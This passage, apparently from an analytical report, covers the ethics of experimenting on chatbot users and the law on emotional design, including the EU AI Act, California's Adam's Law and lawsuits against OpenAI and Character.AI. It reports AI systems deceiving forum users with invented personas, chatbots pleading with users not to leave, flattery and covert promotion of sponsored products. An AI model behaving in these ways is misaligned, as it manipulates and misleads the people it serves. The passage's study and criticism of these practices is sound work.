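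For some replies, another model first guessed the person's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from up to 100 of their earlier posts and comments. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' summary, reports that people credited 18% of these personalised replies with changing their view, compared with 17% of AI replies written without a profile and 3% of human replies. The intervals for the two AI figures overlap almost completely, so the profiling may not have made the replies more persuasive. The analysis excluded more than half of the 1,061 posts because they were later deleted. It's also unclear how much of the AI's advantage over humans came from better arguments and how much from invented life stories.

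The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rules but said disclosing the use of AI would have made the study unfeasible. They had even told the models that users had "provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data", according to iAfrica. The bioethicist Samia Hurst says in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) that study participants must be informed of the risks, even if these are low.

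The forum's moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested persuasion without deceiving anyone, by using a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions. That method can't measure whether a live post changes someone's mind, so following the moderators' standard would have limited what the researchers could learn. But large experiments with paid volunteers had already answered much the same question.

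Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that the university's ethics committee had called the project "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. The advice wasn't binding, and the researchers didn't follow it. The lead researcher received a formal warning, the team decided not to publish, and the committee promised stricter reviews.

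### Why the rules cover universities

The main American rules on human research, known as the Common Rule, apply to research that federal departments conduct or support (Federal Register, *Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects*, 2017). They mostly don't cover companies that test their own products with their own money. Facebook had no duty to follow them, and Cornell University, where two of the researchers worked, decided its review programme didn't cover the study because Facebook had run it for internal purposes.

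The principles behind the rules come from the Belmont Report, which a national commission published in 1979 and the US health department reproduces in *Read the Belmont Report*. The report distinguishes research, which aims at general knowledge, from practice, which aims only to help a particular patient or client. An A/B test on a chatbot fits neither description well. The company tests a hypothesis, but it may want the answer only for itself and may be trying to raise revenue rather than help the user.

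Journals can partly enforce consent by refusing to publish studies done without it, but this gives companies a reason to stop publishing. Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion* describes the argument that the outcry over Facebook's study led companies to keep experimenting without talking about it. It adds that the outcry may also have helped persuade Facebook to set up an internal ethics review.

### Whether a test is worse than a release

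In *New York Times Op-Ed on the A/B Illusion* (2015), the bioethicist Michelle Meyer says she thinks much of the outrage rests on a mistake, which she calls the A/B illusion. She imagines an employer who wonders whether her staff would save more for retirement if her letters told them what colleagues their age were saving. Few people would object if she sent everyone the old letter or sent everyone the new one, even though nobody knows which works better. If she sends each letter to a random half of the staff, she learns which works better, and everyone still gets a letter that would have been acceptable to send to the whole staff. Meyer concludes that the test can't be worse than imposing an untested letter on everyone, and is usually better.

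This argument is strong for chatbots because every release affects someone's feelings, including a release that makes the chatbot colder. If a company with 500 million users tries a new manner on 1% of them and finds that it makes people lonelier, it has exposed five million people instead of the 500 million a full release would have reached.

But Meyer limits her claim to low-risk tests that measure how a practice affects the people subject to it, and that would fail if the company asked for consent first. The law professor Ryan Calo objected that firms sometimes experiment to extract money from customers, and Meyer's conditions exclude such tests. They would also exclude many tests of emotional design, because a company that measures only whether a warmer chatbot brings people back won't learn whether the warmth helps them. OpenAI's flattering update of April 2025 had done well in an A/B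 test.

Her argument also depends on each version being acceptable on its own. If it's wrong to give everyone a chatbot that pleads with users not to leave, it's also wrong to test two kinds of pleading.

Critics can accept all this and still object that a company should not alter people's feelings on a large scale without asking them. Puschmann and Bozdag found that defenders of Facebook's study mostly weighed its drawbacks against its benefits, while critics questioned why the company could decide who became a subject. For someone who thinks people are entitled to a say in what happens to their feelings, an untested release is no better than a test, so Meyer's comparison of the two does not justify either.

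Taken literally, though, that view would require consent for every update, since almost any change of wording might please or annoy someone. A more workable rule would require consent when a company intends an update to change users' attachment, mood or beliefs, or has good reason to expect that it will. The company would then need consent to test whether its chatbot should tell users it missed them, but not to test button colours.

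Grimmelmann rejects the defence that asking for consent first would spoil the results, because if that were reason enough not to ask, informed consent "would never be viable". He has a point about the Zurich experiment, but some minimal-risk medical trials that compare approved treatments go ahead without informed consent.

### Do people object to experiments?

*Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) reports 16 studies in which 5,873 people each judged either a policy or a test comparing two policies. In an example about retirement plans, 19% objected to each policy and 37% to the test. In the four experiments where the researchers sorted people's comments, 18% of those who read about a test complained that nobody had been asked or told, compared with fewer than 1% of those who read about a policy, though nobody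 had been asked about the policy either.

A simpler explanation may be that people object to one of the options being tested rather than to the experiment itself. Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, imagine a test of two desserts, one with dairy and one with peanuts. If 30% of people can't eat dairy and a different 30% can't eat peanuts, 60% will object to the test even if none of them minds experiments. In the retirement example, the two groups of objectors could add up to 39%, enough to account for the 37%. The researchers also estimated how people would have rated the worse of two policies in seven of the scenarios, and the ratings of the tests were about the same.

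To settle this, Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, had 1,955 people rate both policies and the test. About 24% objected to the test but to neither policy, which the dessert explanation can't account for. However, 37% ranked the test best of the three options. According to Aarhus BSS's *Researchers dismantle research bomb*, a later team changed the wording, added countries and found no general aversion to experiments. But Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, point out that the later team got the original result when it repeated the original study.

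A sizeable minority therefore seems to dislike some experiments simply because they are experiments, while most people care more about what is being tested. In Do Better's *Why do people hate corporate experiments?*, Uri Simonsohn advises companies to survey users beforehand on whether they would accept each version outside an experiment. Such a survey is cheap and would probably have stopped several of the companion apps' replies to goodbyes. But approval by most users doesn't mean the rest have consented, and people can approve only of effects they know about.

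### When the product shapes the preference

Suppose a company gives some users a warm chatbot and others a plain one for three months, then asks which they prefer. In this invented example, 70% of those who had the warm one prefer warmth, compared with 40% of those who had the plain one. A survey would therefore have shown 70% approval if the company had given everyone the warm version, and 60% if it had given everyone the plain one. Either way, the company could say that its users liked what it had chosen for them, though at least 30 in every 100 people would favour whichever version they were given.

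Real preferences do change with exposure, though less dramatically. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, friendly chatbots made people keener on AI companionship, while people who used distant chatbots came to like them more over time. In another experiment, most people chose a sycophantic chatbot after only a few turns with it, so some of its appeal is there from the start.

Nearly all our tastes come from exposure, so exposure alone can't invalidate a preference. If a woman learns to love opera after her husband drags her there for a year, her love of it is real. Puschmann and Bozdag discuss a narrower worry from the researcher Christian Sandvig, who uses the term "corrupt personalization" for drawing people's attention to "interests that are not your own". Sandvig admits that such interests are hard to identify.

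One test of informed consent is whether the user would still want the design after learning how the company chose it and what it does to people. For example, a woman might learn that her chatbot asks about her day because users who hear the question renew their subscriptions more often. She may not mind, or she may feel foolish. If she minds, her earlier approval wasn't informed.

Another test is to ask people whether they want to use the chatbot before they start, and again after a few weeks without it. Neither answer is decisive, because people don't know beforehand what they would gain, and during a break they may miss the chatbot simply because they are used to it. But if they wouldn't have agreed at the start and regret using it after a break, their enthusiasm while using it is weak evidence of consent.

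Informed consent assumes that users can tell they're being influenced, and a right to withdraw is of little use to those who can't. Most shoppers didn't notice a chatbot steering them towards sponsored books. The Zurich researchers said nobody on the forum raised concerns that the team's accounts were using AI.

### Children, people in crisis and everyone else

*The Belmont Report* recommends that researchers let people with severely limited understanding choose as far as they are able. A parent can give permission for a young child, and the child can still refuse. Parental permission works less well for a 15-year-old who confides in a chatbot because she doesn't want her parents to know. Her parents also can't assess a risk that the company hasn't described to them.

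An adult's capacity to consent may change within days during a crisis. The Belmont Report recommends reassessing this capacity periodically, but a company can't do that well through a chat window, and it shouldn't show a consent form to someone who has just mentioned suicide. It is better to ask users when they are well. A user could decide in advance whether the chatbot should stop discussing her theories if she seems manic, or whom it should suggest she call.

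Leaving vulnerable people out of tests protects them only until the chatbot's release, when they get a version that nobody has tested on people like them. Meyer makes this point about research generally. Companies could instead begin with small studies supervised by clinicians, in which participants consent and someone watches for harm.

Chatbots also affect people who were never asked for consent, such as a mother whose son asks a chatbot for recipes instead of phoning her, or a man who receives a break-up message that a chatbot wrote. Facebook's experiment also affected the friends whose posts it hid, though the researchers didn't count them as participants. Individual consent can't cover everyone a popular product affects. The philosopher Ibo van de Poel's conditions for acceptable social experiments, which Puschmann and Bozdag list, include consent but also approval by democratically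 legitimate bodies, protection for vulnerable people and a gradual increase in scale.

### Which remedies would help

Opt-in tests satisfy the most conditions. Jeffrey Hancock, one of the researchers on the Facebook study, thought them unrealistic because online experiments are so common, and preferred to notify people afterwards. But a company with a billion users would have ten million volunteers if 1% agreed. It could ask users once a year whether they would accept changes in the chatbot's manner, and describe the kinds of change and their risks without saying which version they had. This approach would keep most of the test's scientific value. The volunteers would still differ from other users, perhaps by being keener on chatbots, so a good result among them would justify only a cautious wider release.

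Telling people afterwards that they were in an experiment is better than never telling them, and it lets them withdraw their data. But it may also hurt people who use companion chatbots. Someone who learns that her companion was affectionate because she was assigned to a test group has lost more than a Facebook user who missed a few posts.

Developers could tell all users about a release by publishing change notes, provided the notes are specific. A note such as "more likely to agree with you" describes a change users can look out for, unlike the uninformative "improved personality." But information alone often does little to change people's choices, as when most shoppers chose sponsored books despite clear labels.

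Independent ethics review can help when asking people first really would ruin a test. Meyer recommends it for such cases but warns that review boards sometimes approve bad studies and block good ones, and that they rarely check what researchers do. American boards must include at least one member from outside the institution and one who isn't a scientist, and she doubts that a panel of company insiders would work as well. The Zurich case suggests that a board also needs the power to reject a study. A board couldn't examine every A/B test at a large company, but it could examine those that change how the chatbot expresses affection, responds to distress or says goodbye.

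Every default affects users, but a company can choose one that leaves them freer to decide. If a chatbot starts out polite and makes no claims to feelings, people can read about the possible effects of a warmer style and choose it before they have grown attached. Some lonely users who would have benefited will never change the setting. The company could therefore offer the warmer style to everyone after a week and, a few months later, ask those who accepted whether they still want it.

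## Laws, regulators and courts

Companies rarely have to ask users before changing a chatbot's manner, but the law may forbid the change or hold them liable for its results. The European Union bans some manipulative AI, while California and New York impose duties on companies offering chatbots that can act as companions. Bereaved families and state governments argue in American courts that older laws on defective products and misleading claims already apply to chatbots.

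### The European ban on manipulation

The ban in Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act has applied since February 2025. The European Commission's guidelines, published that month, divide it into four conditions, and a practice is banned only if it meets all of them. A possible test case is a companion chatbot that replies "Please don't leave, I need you!" when its user types "goodnight".

The ban covers general-purpose assistants as well as companions, but only if the company has put the AI system on the market, put it into service or used it. Any app with European customers meets this condition. The ban exempts research before release, so a laboratory may build a manipulative chatbot to study it. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, so a company couldn't defend the plea by calling it one arm of an A/B test.

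The system must also use a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique. The plea is a good candidate, because it expresses a need that the software almost certainly doesn't have and plays on the user's reluctance to hurt someone. It can count as purposeful even if no one at the company wrote the line, because the Commission looks at what the technique objectively aims to do and includes chatbots that learned manipulation from their training data or from human feedback. A company can still argue that the behaviour was incidental and that it took proper steps to prevent harm. That argument would be hard to make for an app that tries to keep users talking in more than half of its replies to a goodbye, as one did in the audit by De Freitas and colleagues.

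Next, the technique must aim to distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. In the goodbye experiments, the most effective appeal kept people chatting for an extra 82 seconds. Someone who stays another minute, knowing that it's late and that they are talking to software, has arguably lost little of their ability to decide. The case is stronger for a person who tries to leave every night and is still typing at three in the morning. Authorities normally consider the average member of the group a system targets, but they can consider individuals when the manipulation is personalised.

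Finally, the distorted behaviour must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. An extra minute of chat is not significant harm, though the Commission accepts that psychological harm can build up over time. In one of its examples, the ban can cover a companion app that uses emotional cues to make people dependent and encourages addiction-like behaviour, with suicidal behaviour among the possible results. In another, the ban doesn't cover a companion app that uses a humanlike manner to keep people engaged but isn't likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy attachment. Two apps could therefore send identical farewells and be treated differently because of their effects on users.

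A chatbot that appeals once to a user not to leave almost certainly doesn't violate the EU AI Act's prohibitions. Nightly appeals that left people dependent and ill might violate them, but an authority would need evidence linking the appeals to the illness, and the goodbye experiments tested only one exchange. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* treats this causal link as a fifth condition and concludes that the threshold is high and partly subjective.

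Article 5(1)(b) gives children more protection by banning the exploitation of vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. An authority still has to show that significant harm is likely, but it doesn't have to show that the child's ability to make an informed decision was impaired. One of the Commission's examples is a system that simulates human emotions in ways that foster unhealthy attachment in children and manipulate how long they use it. Loneliness doesn't count as a specific social situation because anyone can be lonely, so a lonely adult has to rely on the general ban.

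The ban also does little about hidden selling, because it applies only when significant harm is involved. The Commission says honest persuasion is open about its aims and gives accurate information. A chatbot that secretly promotes sponsored books fails that test, but buying the wrong $7 novel does no significant harm. The same technique could be illegal if used to sell a ruinous loan.

Fines under the Act go up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the limit is the lower figure, so a companion app company with a turnover of €10 million would risk at most €700,000.

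### A small harm to millions

Suppose one chatbot makes each of its ten million European users 0.01 SD lonelier, while another makes 1% of its ten million users a full SD lonelier and leaves the rest unaffected. The average harm is the same, but the second chatbot seriously harms 100,000 people and could meet the test. The first probably couldn't, because the European Commission says that the effects on individuals "should be always material and significant in each case".

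However, the law mentions harm to a "group of persons", and the guidelines list the number of people affected among the factors that make harm significant. Under the guidelines, authorities should also consider indirect and systemic effects. If everyone's distress rose by 0.1 SD, about 6,000 more people per million would cross a threshold for severe distress, assuming a normal distribution. A regulator could call that significant harm to a group.

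But each of those 6,000 people would have moved by only 0.1 SD, from just below the threshold to just above it. The Commission also says the prohibitions should be interpreted narrowly because they carry the highest fines. The more natural reading is that many trivial harms don't add up to a significant one, though scale can make a serious harm worse. The ban is therefore better suited to a chatbot that badly harms a few people, like the simulated chatbots Williams and colleagues trained, than to one that makes a whole population slightly lonelier.

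### Consumer and privacy law

European consumer law applies more easily to the goodbye appeal because it doesn't require significant harm. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive covers misleading or aggressive practices that are likely to make an average consumer take a "transactional decision" they wouldn't otherwise have taken. The Commission's 2021 guidance counts continuing to use a service as such a decision. An authority could argue that a false plea that keeps people in an app breaks the directive even if they stay only a minute longer.

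The Commission also plans a Digital Fairness Act. Its 2025 consultation on the act covered manipulative interfaces, addictive design and unfair personalisation. All three can also occur in a chatbot's conversation, which a law written for buttons and menus could fail to cover.

In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, the company behind the chatbot app Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people. In 2025 it fined Luka €5 million for lacking an adequate age check and a valid legal basis for using people's data. Privacy regulators can act quickly because they don't have to prove that an app made anyone ill. But a company can often satisfy them by fixing its paperwork and age checks, without making the chatbot any less affectionate.

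American federal law has no equivalent of the AI Act's ban, so the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) relies on its general power over unfair or deceptive business practices. In September 2025, it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's developer, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children and how they make money from engagement. The FTC issued these orders as part of a study and did not accuse the companies of breaking the law.

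By October 2026, the FTC was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law. It confirmed that it had subpoenaed both companies, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models. A subpoena can obtain company data that outside researchers can't get, such as the results of an A/B test comparing two ways for a chatbot to say goodbye.

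### Duties on companion chatbots

California's first law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), the text of the law, defines a companion chatbot as one that gives humanlike responses and "is capable of meeting a user's social needs". Companies must tell users that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise take it for a human. They must also have a published procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm and for referring users who express such thoughts to a crisis service.

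A company must always tell users it knows to be minors that they are talking to AI, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires a similar crisis procedure. It also requires companies to tell users of any age that they aren't talking to a human, at the start and every three hours.

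California has since gone much further for children. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, on 10 September 2026. It is named after Adam Raine, a Californian who died by suicide at 16 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. The table compares the three laws:

| | SB 243 | New York | Adam's Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | November 2025 | January 2027, with most duties from July 2027 |
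| Whom it protects | All users, with extra duties for known minors | All users | Minors, and everyone else if the company doesn't determine users' ages |
| Time | Break reminder every three hours for known minors | Reminder every three hours that the chatbot isn't human | Default time limits that only a parent can change |
| Reports | Annual count of crisis referrals from July 2027 | None | Independent audits and incident reports |
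| Who can go to court | Anyone injured by a violation | The state's attorney general | Families, over some of the duties |

Companies can no longer avoid their duties under California law by not knowing how old their users are. Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that apps will mostly rely on a signal from the phone's operating system that places users in one of four age brackets. Companies will need another method for users in web browsers. Proposed state rules would allow estimates from facial analysis, government identification, and cryptographic checks that reveal only whether someone is a minor, but would not let companies rely on users to state their own age.

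Companies that let children use their chatbots must publish a child safety policy and assess the risks before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot. They must also turn off notifications and memory that lasts between conversations by default. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that companies must alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. According to Eichen and Leong, a company that finds a credible and imminent threat can instead give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line, which matters to teenagers who are afraid of their parents.

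### A rule against flattery

Adam's Law regulates some emotional design that earlier laws did not. The California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*, the legislators' own summary, says companies will be liable if they don't take reasonable measures to prevent several kinds of output to children. These include romantic role-play, excessive praise or flattery, and emotionally manipulative messages that tend to foster reliance and promote isolation from family and friends.

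A chatbot message such as "I need you" plausibly fosters reliance. It is less clear whether it also promotes isolation, and a company could argue that the law covers only messages that do both. The line that kept people chatting longest in the experiments, "I want to say one more thing", doesn't obviously do either. A rule aimed at clingy messages could therefore push companies towards messages that arouse curiosity, which work better and annoy people less.

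Excessive praise will also be hard to prove, since Huang and colleagues' automated judge often disagreed with people about what counted as flattery. A child who has written her first poem should probably hear more praise than the poem deserves. The duty to take "reasonable measures" helps because a court can ask whether the company tested for flattery and acted on the results, without deciding how good the poem was.

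Adults in California get these protections only from companies that apply them to everyone instead of determining users' ages. An earlier version of SB 243 would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop companion chatbots from "encouraging increased engagement, usage, or response rates" among users of any age, according to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. It would also have restricted rewards at unpredictable intervals, the method that keeps people playing slot machines. Legislators removed both provisions. The engagement rule would have covered most appeals chatbots make to users to stay when they say goodbye, but it would also have covered a chatbot asking a grieving widower how his week had been.

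In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft measures that would have barred humanlike AI services from obstructing users who wanted to leave, and required the services to stop promptly when asked. The draft would also have banned designing services to replace social contact or induce dependence, and required a reminder to pause after two hours of continuous use. The rule about leaving is much easier to check than the ban on design goals, because an inspector can ask to leave and see whether the service stops.

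### Whether companion laws reach ChatGPT

If most emotional use happens in general-purpose assistants, a law that covers only companion apps will miss most of it. Shi and colleagues criticize SB 243 on these grounds and argue that laws should cover systems based on what they do in practice, whatever their makers designed them for.

The statute's wording already does this in part. Coverage depends on what a chatbot can do, and the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims concludes that a chatbot's purpose doesn't decide whether the law covers it. The exemption for productivity tools protects only chatbots used solely for a short list of business and technical tasks, so it probably doesn't protect ChatGPT. Eichen and Leong think that Adam's Law, which keeps the definition, probably covers some general-purpose chatbots. They read it as covering only chatbots that remember past interactions and meet users'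 social needs when prompted.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* is less sure, and expects uncertainty about general-purpose products to continue. Until a court rules, each company decides whether its product counts as a companion. *Counterfeit Companionship* (Claypool, 2026), from the American consumer group Public Citizen, provides evidence for a broad reading of the law. It cites the flirtatious tone that users noticed in GPT-4o on its first day and the menu of personalities that OpenAI later offered. A company that lets users choose a "Friendly" assistant will struggle to argue that the assistant can't meet a social need.

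Colorado's 2026 law requires age estimation for any conversational AI service open to the public, according to Eichen and Leong. The requirement therefore does not depend on whether a chatbot counts as a companion.

When a law covers chatbots broadly, rules designed for a romantic companion may suit a homework helper badly. A 15-year-old learning algebra with ChatGPT benefits if it remembers what she found difficult last week, but Adam's Law requires such memory to be off by default. Legislators could instead base duties on how a chatbot behaves. Every chatbot would have to avoid manipulative farewells, but only those that offer a continuing relationship would face limits on memory. Someone would then have to detect when an assistant has begun to act like a companion, a change that may take months.

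Shi and colleagues also object that existing rules deal with single conversations, while the effects build up over many. They propose that companies warn new users that chatbots may change whom they turn to for support, notify them when a conversation turns from a task to feelings, and limit memory in emotional conversations. They would also stop companies from counting emotional support towards engagement targets, which deals most directly with the incentive to encourage emotional use. The case for limiting memory is weaker, since Kirk and colleagues found that memory had little effect on how people responded over a month. A notice that a conversation has become emotional might feel like a rebuke to someone who has just admitted to being frightened.

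### Reminders and notices

The three-hour reminder will rarely appear. In the MIT trial of ChatGPT, even the heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes a day. Claypool cites an average of 93 minutes a day on Character.AI, about half of three hours. Someone could talk to a companion for two hours every night for a year without seeing a reminder. The rule will reach people in very long sessions, who may include some of those in most trouble, but it does nothing about the shorter daily use that trials have studied.

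Notices telling users that a chatbot is an AI have a different weakness because, as Luria argues, most users already know this and respond socially anyway. In the experiment on sponsored books, clear labels didn't stop most shoppers from choosing what the chatbot promoted.

Some people need to be told that a chatbot isn't human. Luria recounts a Reuters report about a cognitively impaired man who fell and died on his way to meet a chatbot that had told him it was real. SB 243 might not have helped him, because it requires a notice for adults only if a "reasonable person" would be misled. New York's rule doesn't have this condition, so it protects users like him better. But a notice at the top of the screen is weak protection if the chatbot then contradicts it. Forbidding the chatbot from claiming to be human would be more useful.

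### The lawsuits

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI's developer and Google after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots, died by suicide. She argued that the app was a defective product. The companies asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing in part that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covered the chatbot's words.

In May 2025, federal judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. She said she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court has ruled on that question in this case.

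Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025. They later told the Senate, as Shi and colleagues recount, that ChatGPT had presented itself as his closest confidant and claimed to know him better than his own brother did. OpenAI denied responsibility, saying that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken its terms of use and got around its safeguards.

Both sides' claims about the transcripts could be true, because a chatbot can recommend a crisis line and, an hour later, discourage a teenager from confiding in his family. The number of referrals shows that one safeguard worked some of the time, but not how the conversations as a whole affected him.

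Evidence about populations is hard to use in such cases. In an ordinary civil case, the family has to show that the product more likely than not caused the death. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 in 100,000 people like the victim would die without the chatbot and 12 in 100,000 die with it. The chance that the chatbot caused any given death among its users is then 2 in 12, or about 17%. That chance exceeds one half only if the chatbot more than doubles the risk. On statistics alone, every family would lose, although a product with ten million such users would cause 200 deaths. Families therefore depend on the details of the conversations, which may show that a particular death was very unlike the average case.

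Governments can avoid this difficulty by suing over what a company told the public. On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, following a suit by Florida in June. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), they allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and sometimes assisted suicide or failed to discourage it. OpenAI answers that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on industry-wide rules. The states may not have to prove what caused each death to show that a claim of safety was misleading, but they will need evidence of what the company knew.

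The free-speech question will return if a company challenges one of the new laws. American courts are most suspicious of laws that regulate speech because of its content. A default that turns off notifications regardless of their content should therefore be fairly safe, but a rule against excessive praise plainly concerns content. California could reply that it is regulating the design of a product for children, and that nobody at the company is expressing an opinion when a chatbot tells a 12-year-old that she is its favourite person. That argument is reasonable, but Conway's ruling gives it only limited support because she left the question open.

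### What regulators and researchers can see

The reports that SB 243 requires will contain little information about harm. From July 2027, companies must tell California's Office of Suicide Prevention how many times they referred users to a crisis service in the previous year and describe their procedures. The law doesn't require them to report how many users they have. If a company made 10,000 referrals to a million users one year and 12,000 to two million the next, the published figure would rise by a fifth while the rate fell from 1% to 0.6%. The figure could also rise because the company had become better at detecting distress.

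An earlier, stricter version would have made companies report how often suicidal thoughts came up, including when the chatbot had prompted them, and publish summaries of regular outside audits, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Adam's Law brings audits back for chatbots that children use, but the reports will be confidential, according to *SB 1119*, GovBuddy's summary of the law. The auditors' findings go to the attorney general. Confidentiality may make companies more candid, but it prevents outsiders from checking whether the auditors asked good questions.

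A compliance audit can't show whether children are becoming lonelier. Shi and colleagues want regulators to require independent audits of whether heavy emotional use of chatbots is associated with loneliness and less human contact. Such audits would be valuable because they would have access to company data, but a correlation wouldn't show that chatbots were the cause. Regulators would learn more by requiring companies to release major changes to a chatbot's manner one area at a time, in random order.

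Europe has the strongest law on access to data. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request internal data from very large online platforms and search engines (those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU) to study risks to society. But the Act defines an online platform as a service that spreads users' information to the public, which a private chatbot conversation doesn't do. Character.AI's public library of characters fits this definition better than its private chats do.

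The Act is most likely to apply to an assistant through its search feature. OpenAI reported in 2025 that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU, far above the threshold. Treating the feature as a search engine might give researchers access to data on what ChatGPT finds and recommends. That access wouldn't clearly cover a conversation about someone's divorce in which ChatGPT never searched the web, which is the kind researchers studying loneliness most need. Legislators could fix this by giving researchers a right of access to data from assistants above a certain size, with the privacy safeguards such conversations require.

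### People who would lose access

Adam's Law gives companies a reason to exclude children. Eichen and Leong point out that a company that identifies minors and keeps them out only has to meet the age-checking requirement and publish how it does so. A small developer may find this much cheaper than risk assessments, audits and parental controls. Teenagers would then lose useful products as well as harmful ones, and those already attached to a companion may be distressed to lose it.

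Digital rights groups raised a related objection to California's new restrictions on social media for under-16s, which Newsom signed on the same day. Lecher reports that the Electronic Frontier Foundation warned the restrictions would cut young people off from "essential information and experiences". Adam's Law has drawn wider support, passing the Senate by 39 votes to 0 and the Assembly by 64 to 4. OpenAI backed it for combining protection with "continued access to useful AI tools". OpenAI's support is weak evidence that the law strikes the right balance, since a large company can afford audits that might put a smaller competitor out of business.

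Adults are affected too, because a company can't identify children without checking everyone. A woman who uses a chatbot to discuss an abusive husband may not want to show it her face or passport. The operating-system signal reduces this problem by passing on only an age bracket. A company can also avoid checking by giving everyone the protections designed for children. Adults would then start with a chatbot that doesn't remember them, send them notifications or flatter them.
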